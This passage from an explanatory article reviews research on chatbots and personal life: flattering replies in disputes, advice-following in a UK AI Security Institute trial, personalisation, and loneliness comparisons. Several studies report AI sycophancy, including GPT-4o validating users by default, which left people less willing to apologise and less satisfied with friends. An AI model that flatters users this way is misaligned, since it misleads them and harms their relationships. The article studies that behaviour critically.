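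People who got the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour was about half a point lower, or roughly 10%. In two other experiments, people only imagined being in a dispute, and got a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users who had judged them to be in the wrong. Willingness was about 28% and 21% lower with the reply that took their side.

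In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may explain the effect. This matters because the absent partner cannot give their own view in the conversation. Telling people that a reply came from AI did not protect them, and neither did making its style more machine-like.

None of this shows that flattery makes people less forgiving than talking to nobody would, since everyone got one reply or the other. The flattering version may have hardened people's views, or the other version may have softened them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. In that study, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a flattering chatbot or one that took no side. The flattering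 chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing the other side. But blame and willingness to apologise differ, so the two results could both be right.

Willingness to repair a conflict is not always good. A woman whose boyfriend tries to control whom she sees, for example, may be better off if she stops apologising to him. The experiments show that a chatbot's tone can modestly shift people's intentions to repair a conflict after one conversation, but not how often people acted on those intentions.

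### Less satisfied with the same friends

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some participants discussed personal dilemmas in 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others had no chatbot. Users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

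A user would find that hard to trace to the chatbot. If friends start to seem a little less understanding, the user may well conclude that the friends have changed. Questions about displaced time would not detect this, and the user might not think to mention a chatbot.

The difference is small, and the trial does not show whether the flattering chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, compared with having no chatbot. People without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, while the questions about social satisfaction were in the weekly ones. The neutral chatbot was also unusual. GPT-4o tends to flatter people by default, so the team added a second step to remove validating language from its replies. The conversation topics were mostly situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, where uncritical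 support is likely to matter most.

When 500 other people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% still chose to continue with the flattering one, and they tended to say it understood them best. This is one reason to distrust satisfaction as a measure of a chatbot's effect on someone's relationships.

### Three-quarters followed the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether people act on a chatbot's personal advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

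Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, since the chatbot gave them suggestions too. The 16-point difference is due to discussing a problem. Some of the other reports of following advice may come from people who would have done the same thing anyway, or who felt they ought to say yes.

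The team then asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed advice scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so a woman who had tried a board game at the chatbot's suggestion would typically give the chatbot as much credit as one who had taken its advice about her sister.

The questionnaire results were similar. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up there was no difference. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of people who had discussed hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Similarly, lonely people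 who resolve to make friends and then install an app may improve because of their resolve rather than the app.

The trial found that advice improved people's well-being no more than talking about hobbies with the same chatbot. No group went without a chat, so the phrase "but it does not improve their well-being" in the paper's title applies only to that comparison. The team also sorted the advice by how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was. Very few people received advice in the highest category, so the trial offers little evidence about decisions as serious as ending a marriage.

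People were slightly more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had access to their personal details (77.7%) than when it did not (73.6%). In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) looked at this more closely by giving 992 people relationship advice from AI over five days. The AI had no information about some participants, had access to earlier conversations with others, and had a summary of a personal questionnaire for the rest. How close people felt to the AI, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on the information it had. However, the study did not randomise repeated use, because everyone came back for all five days.

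Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and others that comes closer to separating what people call their relationship with a chatbot from how it affects them. People whose AI could draw on past chats were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but this feature had no effect on their social or emotional health.

### Better than what, and for how long?

Many of these disagreements disappear once it is clear what the chatbot is being compared with. Suppose four groups start with an average loneliness score of 50. After two weeks, people who did nothing are at 48, those who kept a journal and those who used a chatbot are both at 46, and those who texted a fellow student are at 43. Researchers could correctly report that the chatbot reduced loneliness by two points compared with doing nothing, had no effect compared with journaling, or left people three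 points lonelier than texting a fellow student did. For a particular user, the comparison that matters is the one closest to what they would otherwise have done.

Timing explains another part of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues got their favourable results by questioning participants within minutes of a conversation. The trials by Li and by Guingrich and Graziano tested for a difference that lasts between conversations. A user who says "I feel less alone" could mean comfort just after a conversation or a lasting change, and the evidence for short-term comfort is much stronger.

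### People who chose a chatbot and people who were given one

These findings may not apply to committed users, because few people in the trials seem to have formed a bond with the chatbot. Four weeks after the Replika trial, only 22% of the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, whereas 62% of the other group had gone on playing word games. The Replika users' average wish for company was 1.95, about "a little" on the scale, which puts them in a very different position from someone who installs Replika in the week of a divorce.

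Shi and colleagues tested how much choosing a conversation partner matters. In two experiments, 944 people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with AI or with a stranger. About two-thirds preferred AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference.

AI did better than a human stranger mainly among people who had wanted to talk to AI. In that group, those who got AI rated their partner as more empathetic and enjoyed the conversation more than those who got a human. Among people who had wanted a human, AI had no advantage on empathy or enjoyment, although those who got it were somewhat more satisfied. But a language model scored the AI's replies to both groups as equally empathetic.

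A trial that gives a chatbot to anyone who enrols may underestimate how much it helps people who seek one out. The underestimate could be large if strong bonds are rare. If 5 in every 100 people assigned to a companion app came to love it and became less lonely by one standard deviation, while the app had no effect on the other 95, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and Guingrich and Graziano had fewer than 80.

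Committed users can fairly make this objection to the trials, but it is not evidence that they are right about how chatbots have affected them. A better test would recruit people who are about to install a companion app and ask a randomly chosen half to wait a few months. Some would refuse or install it anyway, and making someone in distress wait would raise ethical problems, but those who agreed would at least resemble committed users.

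In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, talking to a stranger changed people's preferences much more than talking to AI did, although the paper's title says AI support "shifts preferences". Judging by the published group sizes, about 68% of the people who talked to AI and 62% of those who talked to a stranger had wanted AI to begin with. Afterwards, 70.1% of the first group and 45.5% of the second would choose AI the next time. Perhaps the second group changed more because strangers turned out to be much less judgmental than they had expected, which someone who confides only in a chatbot has no chance to discover.
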